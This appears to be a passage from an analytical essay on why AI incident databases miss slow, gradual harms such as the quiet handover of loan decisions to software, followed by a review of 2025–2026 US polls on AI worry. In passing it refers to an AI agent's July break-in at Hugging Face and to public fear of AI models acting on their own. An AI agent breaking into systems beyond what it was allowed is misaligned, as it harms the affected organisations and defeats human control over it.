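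The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident that did harm, a hazard that could plausibly do harm, or neither. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, to catch the peak of coverage, so later articles are likely to become separate events.

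This builds something very like Galtung and Ruge's frequency factor into the monitor's software. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a bank has stopped reviewing its software's loan refusals, in June that a second bank has done so, and in October that a third has. The monitor might record three small incidents, or none, but it is unlikely to record one gradual change. The limitation comes from how the monitor collects its material, not from the OECD's definition, which allows an incident to be a "series of events".

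Other databases are unlikely to include harms that build up slowly without a single cause, because of how they define an incident. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and that one of them, AIAAIC, specifies that the event must be sudden.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and record it. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The biases at each stage multiply, much as Galtung and Ruge thought they did between a foreign correspondent and the printed page.

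Mengesha and colleagues, who cite Nixon on slow violence, think that acute, dramatic and novel cases with an articulate victim are the most likely to be noticed. As an example of a case that would probably be missed, they describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No one can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. This example is very close to the handover of loan decisions in premise 5.

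The AI Incident Database, the best known of those that rely on volunteers, is also filtered by what its contributors choose to submit. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent, and that most contributors simply submit an incident after reading about it. In a roundup for February to April 2026, the database's staff acknowledged that deepfake scams were prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends" (AI Incident Database, 2026). They also noted a cluster of incidents involving AI agents, some months before the one at Hugging Face. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn in *From Incidents to Insights* that the number of reports attached to an incident can't be used to measure how much attention it got.

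AI incidents are more likely to be recorded when they involve famous companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies listed in the United States had told investors. It found more incidents linked to OpenAI, which was outside its sample, than to any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. It also cautions that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A regional bank that uses another company's software might never appear in them.

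These biases make it risky to treat a trend in the databases as a trend in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two biases with opposite effects. People report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but each failure may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper describes the second effect as probably much larger. If so, as institutions hand more decisions to AI, databases become less likely to record each failure.

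TIME found that reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of criminals using AI for scams and disinformation had risen eightfold since 2022. Discrimination is one of the most common complaints about software that screens job applicants or borrowers. The software may have become fairer, or reporters may have got used to the story and covered it less, and the data don't show which.

Incidents are also a small part of AI news. The OECD's software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and classifies between 10 and 30 of them as incidents or hazards, depending on which OECD figure is used. The total number of incidents and hazards rose from about 18,935 around 10 November 2026 to about 19,533 three weeks later, or about 28 a day. The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Most AI news is therefore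 still about something other than harm, and the large number of articles about AI is a poor measure of how closely journalists are watching its risks.

The databases do record some slow harms. Of 17 entries that the OECD's monitor dated 1 December 2026, five concerned cyberattacks or weaknesses in computer security, and four concerned faked pictures, voices or posts. But one recorded a lawsuit by parents in eight American states, who claimed that Google's AI tools in schools were eroding their children's critical thinking. The alleged harm was gradual and had no particular date until the parents sued. Another entry described a trend with no single date, the displacement of American farmland by a rapid expansion of data centres.

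A company's figures can have a similar effect. To test their method, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two in 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries. Nine were individual cases or safety tests, and the other three, which described wider patterns, accounted for nearly all of the increase. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The problem had probably been widespread before then, but the database could not show its scale until someone with access to the conversations estimated it.

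For suspected slow harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly argues that subtle persuasion and dependence on a chatbot rarely produce anything a journalist could report, so the true number of cases is likely to be higher than the recorded number.

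### Concern before and after July

Americans were already becoming much more worried about AI before any agent broke into Hugging Face. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since the previous April (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The share who expected it to reduce job opportunities had risen by 14 points, to 70 per cent.

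Later polls also show widespread concern, but they asked different questions:

| Date | Pollster | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos | 47% say AI is bad for humanity |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives |
| May 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | Two-thirds doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use |
| September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people |
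| October 2026 | AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| October 2026 | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 57% say AI is bad for society |

Among people who had an opinion, hostility to AI hardly changed in the 14 months between the poll in the first row (August 2025) and the one in the last (October 2026). The negative share of all respondents rose by ten points, but many people in the first poll must have had no opinion, since less than a third said that AI was not bad for humanity, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. Of those who had one, about 60 per cent were negative. In the October 2026 poll almost everybody chose a side, and 57 per cent were negative.

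The break-in may still have changed what people worried about. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey in which most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own, and even more worried about people using them to harm others. But the CBS survey in May, reported in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), focused on jobs, policy and the companies' motives. The same question was not in both surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the September worry was new.

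The other half of Downs's cycle can't be tested yet either. Downs was thinking of a decline over years, and the latest of these polls came less than three months after the break-in, when new incidents were still being disclosed. The polls also measure how worried people are, not how high a priority they give the issue, and worry about the environment stayed high for decades. A better test would be to ask people every few months to name the country's most important problem, and see whether AI falls down the list when few new incidents are being reported.

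Public opinion doesn't always follow news coverage. Sanchis, whose firm also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, reported that trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent between 2025 and 2026 while coverage became more negative. She thought people were relying more on their own experience of using AI. That fits Zucker's view that news has less influence on what people think about things they encounter in daily life.

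### Whether the incidents taught people about the slower process

There is a good case that the news covered loss of control better in 2026 than the argument about slow harms predicts. It was no longer a subject only for specialists. The Associated Press reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that about eight in ten American adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

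People may also connect the dramatic and gradual versions of the problem more readily than researchers do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the agency interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where AI was going. These remarks would fall into separate categories in a classification of AI risks, but he seems to have seen them as parts of one worry.

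The strongest evidence for this view comes from the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, which asked about several risks separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of a slow harm, people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Hacking ranked highest, at 73 per cent, as one might expect after a summer of break-ins.

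This suggests that people don't worry only about what makes a good headline. But the question is about individuals coming to depend on AI, which people can notice in their own lives, for example when they can no longer write a letter without it. It doesn't mention employers or governments handing decisions to AI, which people are much less likely to see. The worry was also more common among people under 50, at 67 per cent. Younger people report using AI more, so they may have learned about dependence from their own habits rather than from news about Hugging Face.

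Futurism reports that 67 per cent of the people in the August 2025 poll already believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. The July break-in can at most have made that fear more specific, and it may have focused it on the wrong thing. A person who wants AI "under human control" might want stronger barriers around OpenAI's tests, or a human official to read their benefits claim.

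An experiment like Iyengar and Kinder's could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show some people a news report about the break-in and others a report about something else, then ask everyone whether a bank should let software refuse a loan without a person checking. If the first group were more likely to want the check, they would have learned something about the slow process from news of a dramatic incident. If they were only more afraid of hackers, even a year full of stories about AI and control could leave most people no better informed about the decisions that institutions around them were giving up.
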